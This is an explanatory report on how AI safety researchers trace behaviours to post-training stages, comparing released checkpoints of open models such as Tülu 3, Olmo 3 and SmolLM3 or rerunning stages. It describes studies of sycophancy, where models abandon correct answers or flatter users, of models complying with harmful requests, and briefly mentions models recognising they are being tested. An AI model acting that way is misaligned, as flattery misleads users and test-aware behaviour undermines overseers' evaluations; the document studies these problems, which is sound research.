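# Retraining models or studying released checkpoints in AI safety experiments

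## The stages of post-training and what open releases contain

A chat assistant begins as a neural network that predicts the next piece of text, and its developer then trains it in several more rounds before releasing it to the public. Safety researchers want to know which round produces a given behaviour, such as flattery, deception or a readiness to help with crimes. Some developers make this easier by publishing the data for each round and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Researchers can study the checkpoints as they are or rerun part of the training with something changed.

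In preference training, the developer gives the model pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one of each pair marked as better. To test whether this made a model more willing to answer harmful requests, a researcher could send the same few hundred harmful requests to the published checkpoints from just before and just after preference training, and count how many each one answers. This shows whether willingness rose during preference training, but not whether the pairs that touch on safety contributed. To find that out, the researcher could train two copies of the earlier checkpoint, one on all the original pairs and one without the pairs that touch on safety, and compare how many of the same requests each answers.

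Developers' own reports sometimes give a partial answer. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports safety scores for its largest model, which has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), after each round of training. The model's average over six safety tests fell by 2.2 points during preference training, from 87.7 to 85.5, then rose to 86.7 after the final round. These figures don't show whether the preference pairs, the speed of training or chance caused the drop, and an average over six tests is only a rough measure of how readily the model answers harmful requests.

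### From raw text to assistant

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computation. The developer feeds the network trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and adjusts the parameters so that the network gives a higher probability to each token given the ones before it. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports 4.05 trillion tokens for its 7-billion-parameter model, most of them from web pages. The result is the base model, which continues text but doesn't consistently answer questions. Given a request for help with picking a lock, it might continue with instructions, a forum argument about them, or another request.

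Some base models have already been trained on instruction data, so they are not cleanly separate from assistants. Walsh and colleagues spent the last 5 to 10 percent of their training computation on "midtraining", a shorter phase on better text, drawing on a pool that includes 17 billion tokens of instruction data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. A base model that behaves a little like an assistant may therefore have learned this in midtraining rather than from the open web.

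Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, which produces the base model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. SFT uses the same objective as pretraining on different data. For a prompt $x$ and an example response $y$, the developer minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to that response. If the examples include many polite refusals of dangerous requests, the model should learn to refuse such requests. Without those examples, it has to extrapolate from the others.

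Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, is the commonest form of preference training in open releases. Each training example has a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].
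$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the model from the start of the stage, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly the loss flattens as the gap between the two responses grows, and therefore how far the model drifts from the reference model.

Suppose a user asks for help opening a neighbour's locked door. The preferred response declines and suggests calling the neighbour, and the rejected response gives instructions. At the first step the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios equal one and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. If, after some training, the log-probability of the refusal has risen by 2 and that of the instructions has fallen by 3, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the bracketed term is $0.1 \times (2+3) = 0.5$ and the loss is about 0.47. Because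 the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, it would also fall if both responses became less likely and the log-probability of the instructions fell further. In that case, probability moves to responses outside the pair. This is one reason why the trained model's behaviour can't be reliably predicted by reading the preference data.

The effect of preference training also depends on how the preferred responses were chosen. Lambert and colleagues built their pairs by comparing responses from their own SFT model with responses from other models. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* (2025), a newsletter post from the development team, reports that the preferred response in Olmo 3's pairs came from Qwen3 32B, a fairly strong Alibaba model, and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a tiny model in the same family. This rule doesn't take into account whether a response is harmful. The pairs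 therefore train the model to refuse dangerous requests if the larger Qwen model refuses them more reliably than the small one, and to comply if it just answers them more competently.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that Lambert and colleagues introduced, trains a model without example responses. The model writes its own attempts at a prompt, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The developer maximises $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]$, where the reward $r$ is positive if the check succeeds and zero otherwise. For a school maths problem, the program compares the final number with the known answer. For an instruction such as "write exactly three paragraphs", it counts paragraphs. Tülu 3's reward data covered maths and precise instructions, not replies to dangerous requests, so any change in the model's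 safety during that stage was a side effect. Ettinger and colleagues later extended the approach to code and to general chat, where correctness is harder to check.

The usual order is SFT, DPO, then RLVR, but this is a convention. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss university project that runs reinforcement learning before DPO. Measuring the effect of preference training on Apertus therefore means measuring its effect on a model already changed by reinforcement learning, while in Olmo 3 the model has just finished SFT.

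### What changes between two checkpoints

All of these stages fit one expression. If $M_{k-1}$ is the model that enters stage $k$ and $M_k$ the model that leaves it, then

$$
M_k = T(M_{k-1},\ \text{data},\ \text{method},\ \text{settings},\ \text{seed}),
$$

where $T$ stands for the act of training. Settings include the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and the length of the run. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices, such as the order in which the examples arrive.

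Let $B(M)$ be the share of harmful requests that model $M$ answers. Comparing the released checkpoints from before and after a training stage gives $B(M_k) - B(M_{k-1})$. This difference is a causal effect, since that stage alone turned $M_{k-1}$ into $M_k$. But it is the combined effect of the stage's training pairs, loss, settings and random seed on that particular starting model.

A post-training stage can change a model through more than its training data. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, describe a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised sub-networks. During DPO they froze one of the two mechanisms that spread tokens across the sub-networks and set the other to zero, so the differences between their SFT and DPO checkpoints reflect this change in settings as well as the preference data. For Olmo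 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues trained four SFT runs in parallel at different learning rates, then used evaluation and merging to choose the final checkpoint. The published checkpoint therefore depends partly on the benchmarks used to select it, which the weights alone don't reveal.

Training results also depend on chance. Walsh and colleagues ran midtraining for the 7B OLMo 2 three times with the data in different random orders, then averaged the parameters of the three results. For the 13B and 32B models, they averaged four runs each. They averaged because this gives a better model, which implies that the separate runs ended with different parameters. Developers don't usually repeat and average post-training stages this way, and a single published checkpoint doesn't show how much the result would have differed with another seed.

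Rerunning a stage lets the researcher change one input and keep the others fixed. The researcher trains a control from $M_{k-1}$ on the original data and a treated model from the same $M_{k-1}$ on altered data, using the same method and settings. Any difference in $B$ between them is then due to the data or to chance. The control should be a fresh run, because the released $M_k$ also reflects the developer's software version, hardware and choice among candidates, which the treated model does not share. Separating a data effect from chance takes several runs of each, even with a fixed seed, because the same seed shuffles a different dataset into an unrelated order.

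In DPO, the starting model $M_{k-1}$ supplies both the initial parameters and the frozen reference in the loss. In Tülu 3 it also affects the training data, because the preference pairs include the SFT model's own responses. A researcher who changes the SFT data and then reruns DPO has to decide whether to generate new pairs. Keeping the old pairs holds the preference data constant, but trains the new model on comparisons that include responses from the SFT model it replaced. Generating new pairs is closer to what the developer would have done, but it changes the preference data as well as the starting model.

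### The range of options

Comparing released checkpoints is the least expensive design because it needs no training, but it can only separate the stages that have their own checkpoints. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions to see how post-training altered their judgments. It could trace the change to a particular stage only in the two models with checkpoints for every stage.

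Scoring the released data also doesn't require training the main model. A researcher with the preference set for the lock-picking question could count the pairs in which the preferred response complies with a dangerous request, or use a model's internal activity to estimate which examples push towards compliance. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) score data in a similar way for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user, and warn that such scores are suggestive but do not establish cause. The score is a prediction of what training on those examples would do, and testing it requires a training run.

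In a single-stage rerun, the researcher starts from a released stage checkpoint, retrains the next stage with one thing changed, and stops there. This suits a question about preference training, because the effect is measured right after the stage suspected of causing it. It is weaker evidence about the finished assistant, because a later stage may undo or amplify the change. A multi-stage rerun carries the change through two or more consecutive stages, but it takes more computation and requires decisions such as whether to regenerate the preference pairs.

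Pretraining a model from scratch gives control over everything, including the text that the base model learns from, but it is rarely practical at the sizes people use. Ettinger and colleagues spent roughly 56 days training and evaluating Olmo 3 Think 32B, about 47 of them on pretraining and its follow-up phases. Smaller versions are feasible, and the same team published sample data mixes of 150 billion tokens for pretraining and 10 billion for midtraining so that others could experiment with less computation.

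Some releases also contain experiments that the developer has already run, which blurs the choice between studying checkpoints and retraining models. Ettinger and colleagues trained several versions of the 7B Olmo 3 by reinforcement learning directly from the same base model, skipping SFT and DPO. This family, called RL-Zero, has separate versions for maths, code, instruction following and general prompts. To the extent that the settings match, these models differ only in their data. The same report describes another near-controlled pair at 32B. After the first release, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think, so the two Think models differ mainly in how long that stage lasted. Anyone who wants to know whether more reinforcement learning changes a behaviour can begin by running both. The release doesn't include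 variations that its developers had no reason to try, and safety researchers' questions tend to concern those variations.

### Open-weight and fully open releases

Anyone can download the final weights of an open-weight model, but its training data and earlier checkpoints stay private. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and most of the Chinese models are open-weight. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and checkpoints. Every design above except pretraining from scratch requires some of these additional materials. With only the weights, a researcher can still fine-tune the finished model but cannot redo preference training from the checkpoint that preceded it.

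Fully open models are the minority. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of how much developers disclose about pretraining, covers 41 releases from 17 model families, up to 29 August 2026. It sorts them into 27 that offer open weights and 14 that also offer substantial access to code and data. The audit covers a selection of releases, so this proportion may not hold for all releases. Its criteria for the second group are also looser than this report's definition of fully open, since they do not require checkpoints from each stage.

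A stage checkpoint is the model at the end of a training stage, such as SFT, while an intermediate checkpoint comes from partway through a stage. For the question about harmful requests, a series of intermediate checkpoints from DPO would show whether the model's willingness to comply rose steadily or jumped at some point. A jump could then be matched to the examples the model was training on at the time. Releases tend to include more intermediate checkpoints from pretraining. Walsh and colleagues published thousands for OLMo 2. Ettinger and colleagues write that they release all of theirs, but they say this in their account of base-model training.

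Most studies that use such material rely on the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, which has built two lines of work that later merged. The OLMo line, which began in February 2024 and was revised that April, consists of models pretrained in the open, following earlier fully open projects such as Pythia and Amber. Tülu is a series of post-training recipes for other organizations' base models. Tülu 2 appeared in 2023, and Tülu 3 followed in November 2024, built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Walsh and colleagues then applied the Tülu 3 recipe to their own base models to make OLMo 2, so one model family was open from pretraining data through reinforcement learning. The OLMo 2 models came out between November 2024 and April 2025, judging by the dates in their names. Ai2 announced Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025 and released the 3.1 update on 12 December.

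Ai2's *Newsletter archive* lists Olmo Hybrid, an experiment with a different architecture, in March 2026, but Ai2's news list for August to November 2026 shows no successor to Olmo 3. The newest general-purpose releases with a checkpoint for each stage come from other developers, as the table shows. SmolLM3 is a small model from the company Hugging Face, and its preference stage uses APO, a relative of DPO.

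| Release | Sizes (parameters) | Post-training, in order | Checkpoints | Data | Code and licence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (November 2024) | 8B, 70B, 405B | SFT, DPO, RLVR | One per stage at every size | SFT mix, a separate preference mix for each size, RLVR prompts; nothing for pretraining | open-instruct; weights carry Meta's Llama 3.1 terms | Lambert and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 (2024–25) | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | SFT, DPO, RLVR | One per stage, plus thousands of intermediate ones | Every stage | OLMo, OLMo-core, open-instruct; Apache 2.0 wherever possible | Walsh and colleagues |
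| Olmo 3 and 3.1 (2025) | 7B, 32B | SFT, DPO, RLVR; RL-Zero (7B) goes straight from base to RL | One per stage, plus intermediate ones from base-model training | Every stage | OLMo-core, Open Instruct; Apache 2.0 | Ettinger and colleagues |
| SmolLM3 | 3B | SFT, APO | Base, SFT, APO, final | Every stage | Open training recipes | Yang and colleagues |
| Instella-MoE (September 2026) | 16B, of which 2.8B active per token | SFT, DPO, RL | Six, from pretraining to the final model | Mixtures for every stage | Training code and configurations | Liu and colleagues |
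| Apertus 1.5 (October 2026) | 8B, 70B | SFT, long-context SFT, RLVR, DPO; the 8B adds a last alignment stage | Base, SFT, RL, DPO; the 8B also has a separate final model | Every stage, including the preference pairs | Pretraining and post-training code; Apache 2.0, gated download | Xu and colleagues |

VentureBeat's *Ai2's Olmo 3 family challenges Qwen and Llama with efficient open reasoning* reports that Olmo 3 is released under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows modification and commercial use. The appendix of *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) gives the exact repository names for most of the Ai2 checkpoints. It lists an extra checkpoint for the 1B OLMo 2, taken partway through reinforcement learning, between two rounds of RLVR. The larger OLMo 2 models in the list have no such checkpoint.

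Two recent releases do not fit the table's columns. The first is K2 Horizon, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The National's *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* (2026) reports six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The largest model in the table with public pretraining data is the 70B Apertus 1.5. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* lists weights, data, code and intermediate checkpoints for K2 Horizon. Both articles rely on the developer's description, and neither breaks the checkpoints down by post-training stage, which a safety study would need. The second release, described in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026), has five fully open models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with intermediate checkpoints. They make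 pretraining experiments affordable, but they are base models only, so they have no preference-training stage to study.

### Where the openness runs out

Lambert and colleagues call Tülu 3 fully open, but that is true only of its post-training. Its base model is Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data Meta has not published, a limit that Yang and colleagues note in their own study. If the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint answers some kind of harmful request, a researcher can search the SFT data for the cause, but if nothing turns up, they cannot check whether the behavior came from Llama's pretraining. This matters less for studies of preference training itself, since $M_{k-1}$ is available whatever data went into it. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from 1 December 2026, also presents a model as fully open, in this case a 4-billion-parameter research agent. According to a Japanese news item on HeadTopics (2026),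 the agent was trained from Qwen3.5-4B, which Liu and colleagues class as open-weight.

Olmo 3's pretraining data and preference pairs are public, but Qwen models wrote the responses in those pairs, and their training data is not public. A researcher can read every response in the set but can't trace why Qwen3 32B answered one borderline request and declined another, because that depends on the data Alibaba trained it on. Whatever tendencies Qwen3 32B has pass into Olmo 3 through the preferred responses.

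The largest gap in the released data is for reinforcement learning. The files published for SFT and DPO contain the text the model trained on, but those for RLVR contain only prompts and the answers or rules needed to compute a reward. Lambert and colleagues list such sets for two maths benchmarks and for instruction following, and Ettinger and colleagues also describe their reinforcement-learning data as prompts. In this stage the model trained on its own attempts, which it generated as its parameters changed during the run, and the releases do not include them. Researchers therefore cannot score the training data for this stage as they can for SFT. They can sample new attempts from the checkpoints before and after the stage, which approximates the attempts made at the start and end but not those in the middle, or they can rerun the stage and save the attempts.

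Some neighbouring published checkpoints are also separated by more than one round of training. Liu and colleagues' final stage consists of reinforcement learning on instruction following and then distillation from several teacher models, with one checkpoint at the end of both. The 8B Apertus 1.5 went through five rounds of post-training but has four post-training repositories. Long-context fine-tuning has no repository of its own, so one of the differences between neighbouring checkpoints combines its effects with those of another round. SmolLM3's final model scores differently from its APO checkpoint in Yang and colleagues' tests, even though no RLVR stage lies between the two.

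Repositories also change after publication. Ettinger and colleagues report that the developers of K2-V2, an earlier model from the LLM360 project, uploaded an updated pretraining checkpoint in January 2026, after Olmo 3 had come out, and that some of the paper's comparison scores use it. The same model name can therefore refer to different parameters a few months apart. *Answering in the User's Variety* guards against this by recording each checkpoint's hash, which identifies the exact version of the files. This precaution matters even more in a rerun, because if the control and treated models start from different versions of $M_{k-1}$, they differ in their starting parameters as well as the treatment, and the results would not show it.

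## Comparing behaviour across released checkpoints

Two studies from November 2026, one on sycophancy and one on help with harmful requests, sent the same prompts to every checkpoint in a series to see at which stage the answers changed. Both tested Olmo 3 7B.

### Sycophancy in three model families

Preference training is the usual explanation for sycophancy. People who compare two responses often favour a well-written one that agrees with them, so a model trained on their choices could learn to agree. Yang and colleagues checked this explanation on SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), Tülu 3 (8 billion) and Olmo 3 Instruct (7 billion), the version of Olmo 3 that answers without first writing out its reasoning. For each family they tested the base model and the checkpoints after SFT, after preference training and at the end of post-training. They used three published benchmarks and had other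 language models label the responses.

SycEval measures whether a model gives up a right answer when the user objects. The researchers took 500 school maths problems and 500 medical questions and recorded each model's first answer. When that answer was right, GPT-5.5 made up a wrong answer and an argument for it. The objection came in four strengths, from a plain statement that the model was mistaken to a made-up journal citation. The tested model received each one twice, once as a reply to its answer and once before the question in a new conversation. The score is the share of these objections that turned a right answer into a wrong one.

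The second benchmark, from a set that Anthropic published, measures how often a model agrees with the user on matters of opinion. Each item is a short biography in which the user states a view on politics, philosophy or language research, followed by a question about which of two stances the model takes. The score is the share of clear answers that match the user's view, so 50% is neutral.

ELEPHANT covers personal advice, where there is often no right answer. It includes 3,027 open-ended questions, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 3,777 statements that rest on an assumption. A judge marks whether each response validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance (indirectness) and accepts the user's framing. The headline score averages four of these rates: validation and indirectness on the open-ended questions, validation on the Reddit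 posts, and framing on the statements.

| Benchmark | Model | Base (%) | After SFT (%) | After preference training (%) | Final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
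| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine rows, the SFT checkpoint scores at least 92% as high as the preference-trained one. Preference training raises the score in four rows, by 4.2 points on average, and lowers it or leaves it unchanged in the other five. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the primary cause of sycophancy, and that most sycophancy is already present after pretraining and SFT.

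The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes whatever the model did before SFT. On the opinion benchmark, Tülu 3's base model already scores 78% as high as the preference-trained model. The increase at each training stage is a better guide. Tülu 3's opinion score rises by 19.9 points between the base model and the end of DPO. SFT still contributes more of that increase (12.7 points), but DPO contributes over a third (7.2 points).

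Olmo 3 accounts for three of the four increases during preference training, and its score rises on every benchmark. Its opinion score also differs from the others because more than half of the rise comes in the final RLVR stage, which adds 11.7 points after 8.0 from SFT and 2.2 from DPO. Tülu 3's RLVR stage adds 1.5 points. Only Olmo 3's RLVR stage covered general chat, which might explain the difference, although Tülu 3 also had less room to rise. No released Instruct checkpoint separates the chat part of that stage from the rest.

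Some component scores change more than the headline averages. During DPO, Olmo 3 becomes much more validating on the Reddit posts (74.0% to 87.6%) and more indirect (65.8% to 83.9%), but it accepts the poster's framing less often (87.7% to 70.5%). Tülu 3's indirectness on the same posts rises by about 16 points during DPO. The headline ELEPHANT score excludes indirectness on the Reddit posts, where both models show their largest increase from preference training. On SycEval, Olmo 3's rise after SFT comes entirely from maths, where the rate rises from 46.9% to 60.6% by the final model. The rate on medical questions falls from 86.7% to 81.6%.

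SmolLM3 also has a checkpoint from midtraining, between the base model and SFT. Its opinion score is 71.4% for the base model, 96.1% after midtraining and 91.8% after SFT. Comparing only the base and SFT checkpoints would attribute a 20-point rise to SFT, when the score rose during midtraining and fell slightly during SFT. On SycEval, the midtraining checkpoint abandons right answers 24.5% of the time, far less often than the base or SFT model. SFT therefore more than doubled this rate, even though the SFT model scores lower than the base model.

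Scores for base models are the least reliable part of this evidence, because base models can't be tested in quite the same way. The later checkpoints receive a conversation, while a base model receives text to continue. When the objection follows the model's reply, SycEval ends that text with "Revised Answer:", which invites a changed answer. On ELEPHANT, only 15% to 48% of the base models' responses were coherent and relevant, and the headline score uses only those. A further test asked for a bare verdict on each Reddit post. Olmo 3's base model sided with the poster 99.7% of the time and SmolLM3's 0.2% of the time, because each gave nearly the same verdict on every post. Comparing SFT checkpoints with preference-trained ones avoids these problems, but SycEval counts only questions that the model first answered correctly, so a checkpoint that is better at maths is scored on a different set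 of questions.

The choice of benchmark can also change the answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubles after DPO and stays up through RLVR. No benchmark in the table shows a rise of more than 4 points for that model during DPO. Both results can be right because they measure different things, but the conclusion that preference training adds little then applies only to particular tests. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) depends less on any one wording because it gives a model 81 versions of each multiple-choice question, one plain and 80 that name an answer option.

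### What scoring the training data adds

Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of sycophancy in the training data itself. They took 450 items from the opinion benchmark and ran each through the final model twice, once ending with the answer letter that agrees with the user and once with the other letter. They then averaged the difference in the network's internal activity at one layer:

$$
\mathbf{v}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\mathbf{a}(p_i,c_i^{+})-\mathbf{a}(p_i,c_i^{-})\right].
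$$

Here $N$ is 450, $\mathbf{a}(p_i,c_i^{+})$ is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity when prompt $p_i$ ends with the agreeing answer, and $\mathbf{a}(p_i,c_i^{-})$ is the same for the disagreeing answer. The result, $\mathbf{v}$, is a direction that points from disagreement towards agreement. The score of a training example $x$ is

$$
s(x)=(\bar{\mathbf{a}}(x)-\boldsymbol{\mu})\cdot\hat{\mathbf{v}},
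$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{a}}(x)$ is the model's average activity while it reads the example, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average over all the training data they scored, and $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ is $\mathbf{v}$ scaled to length one. A positive score means that the example activates the direction more than typical training data does.

By this measure, SFT and preference data look similar, with average scores of 0.025 for both in SmolLM3, 0.052 for SFT and 0.066 for preference data in Olmo 3, and 0.014 and 0.001 in Tülu 3. But counting repeats, SmolLM3 was trained on about 43 times as many examples in SFT as in preference training, Olmo 3 on about 17 times as many, and Tülu 3 on about 7 times as many. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family are also SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues take this as further evidence that models get most of their sycophantic training material during SFT.

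However, the average score is a poor guide to the effect of preference data, because DPO trains on the difference between the preferred and the rejected response. The data can therefore push a model towards sycophancy even if its average score is zero. In the three families, the preferred responses score 0.020 to 0.025 higher than the rejected ones, so preference training favours the sycophancy direction in all of them. The size of the dataset doesn't show how strongly.

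It is also unclear how much of the score reflects sycophancy. Olmo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of grade-school maths problems about invented characters, such as a beef farmer who weighs his cows to check a news report. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring data tends to contain people's names and words like "pleased" and "glad". A model that imitates such text may learn a cheerful tone without learning to agree with mistaken users.

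To check that the direction affects behaviour, they added it to the models' internal activity as the models answered 20 prompts in which the user sought approval, such as for a plan to propose at a friend's wedding during the vows. On a judge's 100-point scale, sycophancy rose by 26.5 points in SmolLM3 and 20.2 in Tülu 3. In Olmo 3 it rose by 0.8, with a standard error of 3.4, and by 7.2 when they used a different layer. The check is therefore weakest for Olmo 3, the family in which preference training raised sycophancy most consistently. For Tülu 3, the ranking of datasets depends heavily on whether the direction comes from the base model or the final one, as the two rankings have a correlation of only 0.18.

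The scoring does identify specific datasets as possible causes. A researcher who wants a less sycophantic SmolLM3 could start by removing its highest-scoring dataset, a collection of summaries, and retraining. The scoring also takes little compute. Scoring all of SmolLM3's data took about 35 minutes on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and choosing the layer took 20 to 24 hours on the same kind of card for each of the two larger models. But the scoring can't explain the biggest jump in Olmo 3's opinion score, because the release has no stored responses from the RLVR stage.

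### Unsafe answers in twelve Olmo 3 checkpoints

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, applied the same design to harmful requests. They tested all the main 7B versions of Olmo 3: the base model, three stages each of Instruct and Think, and five RL-Zero models, which skip SFT and DPO. They used 1,200 prompts from AILuminate and 436 from SORRY-Bench, both public benchmarks. Each checkpoint answered every prompt once, always choosing its most likely next token, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answer was unsafe.

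| Checkpoint | Unsafe on SORRY-Bench (%) | Unsafe on AILuminate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2 | 18.2 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| RL-Zero, maths | 35.1 | 39.2 |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7 | 32.8 |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3 | 13.9 |
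| RL-Zero, general | 55.7 | 59.3 |
| RL-Zero, mixed | 20.2 | 25.8 |

SFT made by far the largest difference, cutting Instruct's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench from 39.0% to 3.0%. DPO then raised the rate for both versions on both benchmarks. The rate also rose when scored by SORRY-Bench's own judge, which labels far more answers as compliant, from 14.2% to 24.9% for Instruct and from 34.9% to 46.3% for Think. Reinforcement learning then lowered the rate in three of the four comparisons, but Instruct's rate on AILuminate kept rising and ended at about twice its post-SFT level.

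Latif and colleagues also ran the Instruct SFT checkpoint twice with identical settings and got unsafe rates of 3.0% and 3.9% on SORRY-Bench, and 4.8% and 5.4% on AILuminate. Only 63% of the responses on SORRY-Bench and 55% on AILuminate were identical, character for character. The 0.9-point gap on SORRY-Bench is four prompts. The final Instruct model's 3.9% is therefore indistinguishable from the SFT checkpoint's score on that benchmark, and the DPO rise from 3.0% to 5.3%, about ten prompts, is only modestly larger than the run-to-run noise. The DPO rise on AILuminate is about 50 prompts, which is much harder to attribute to such noise.

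In a paired comparison, the final Think model gives more unsafe answers than the final Instruct model, by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench (95% interval 1.2 to 6.2) and 5.6 points on AILuminate (3.7 to 7.5). Latif and colleagues warn that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training a model to reason, because the two versions differ in their data and objectives. The SORRY-Bench gap also falls just short of the stricter threshold they calculate to account for running six such tests. In addition, Think could write up to 12,000 tokens per response, while Instruct was limited to 1,024, so any harmful content Instruct would have produced after that point went uncounted.

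Latif and colleagues describe the two versions as branches from the same base model, but according to *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), Olmo 3 Instruct starts from the Think SFT checkpoint. If so, the Instruct SFT checkpoint is the Think SFT checkpoint after another round of SFT, and that extra round lowered the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench from 8.9% to 3.0%. Think and Instruct already differ more at this stage than the final models do. Much of the difference between them could come from the extra round and have little to do with reasoning.

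The same fact affects the sycophancy study. The change that Yang and colleagues attribute to SFT in Olmo 3 spans two rounds of SFT, but the only SFT data they scored for Olmo 3 was the Instruct mix, which omits the data from the first round.

Keeping the weights fixed separates some of the effect of reasoning from the effect of training. Qwen3 models have a switch that turns visible reasoning on or off, and Latif and colleagues tested four sizes both ways. Turning reasoning on raised the unsafe rate from 47.1% to 52.8% in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The increases were smaller in the two larger models, and the 1.7-point rise at 8 billion parameters was not statistically significant. Reasoning before answering can therefore raise the unsafe rate without any change in training. Finding out whether it does so in Olmo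 3 Think would require testing that model with its reasoning suppressed.

The RL-Zero rows come closer to a controlled comparison, because the five models share a starting point. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench range from 10.3% for instruction following to 55.7% for general prompts, compared with 39.0% for the base model. The data and rewards used in reinforcement learning can therefore change this behaviour a lot in either direction. The rates don't explain the changes, because a low rate can reflect refusals, garbled answers or evaluation awareness (a model recognising that it is being tested). When Latif and colleagues made the Instruct SFT model's word choice very random, its score from SORRY-Bench's judge fell to zero because the output had become nonsense.

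### What a difference between stages leaves mixed together

The data, objective and amount of training all change from one stage to the next, so comparing the score changes from two stages doesn't compare SFT and DPO as methods. Tülu 3's SFT stage went through 939,000 examples twice and raised the model's opinion score by 12.7 points, while its DPO stage went through 273,000 pairs once and raised it by 7.2. Counting both SFT passes, DPO raised the score about four times as much per example. This calculation is rough, because training effects don't simply add up and the learning rates differ. But it shows that SFT's larger total gain may come from the greater amount of training, and a developer who doubled the preference data might get a different ranking.

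The effect attributed to each training stage also depends on the order of the stages. Suppose the SFT data and the preference data each contain enough flattery to make a model sycophantic. In an invented example, a model trained on neither kind of flattery agrees with users 70% of the time, either kind alone raises this to 90%, and both together raise it to 92%. The released checkpoints would score 70% before SFT, 90% after SFT and 92% after DPO, so comparing them would attribute 20 points to SFT and 2 to DPO. Yet if the developer removed the flattery from the SFT data only, the final model would still score 90%. Comparing the checkpoints can't show this, because nobody trained a model on the preference data without the SFT data before it. The same problem affects SmolLM3's opinion score, which was above 90% before preference training began and had little room to rise.

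The error bars in both studies reflect the choice of prompts and, on the opinion benchmark, randomness in the model's answers. They don't cover random variation between training runs. Olmo 3's 3.3-point rise on SycEval during DPO might be typical of that recipe, or the rise might vary from 0 points in one run to 6 in the next.

The three model families share training data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. Yang and colleagues' dataset lists show that SmolLM3's preference data includes the Tülu 3 preference mixture and that its SFT data includes part of Tülu 3's. Olmo 3's SFT data also contains several Tülu 3 datasets. Its midtraining data includes the Tülu 3 SFT set as plain text, so the Olmo 3 base model was already trained on some of the material that the study counts as SFT data for Tülu 3.

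These results support only a narrow version of the claim that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy. In these three pipelines, on these benchmarks, most of the measured sycophancy was present before preference training began. Preference training mostly changed the overall scores by a few points, with larger increases in Tülu 3's opinion score and on the Reddit advice posts.

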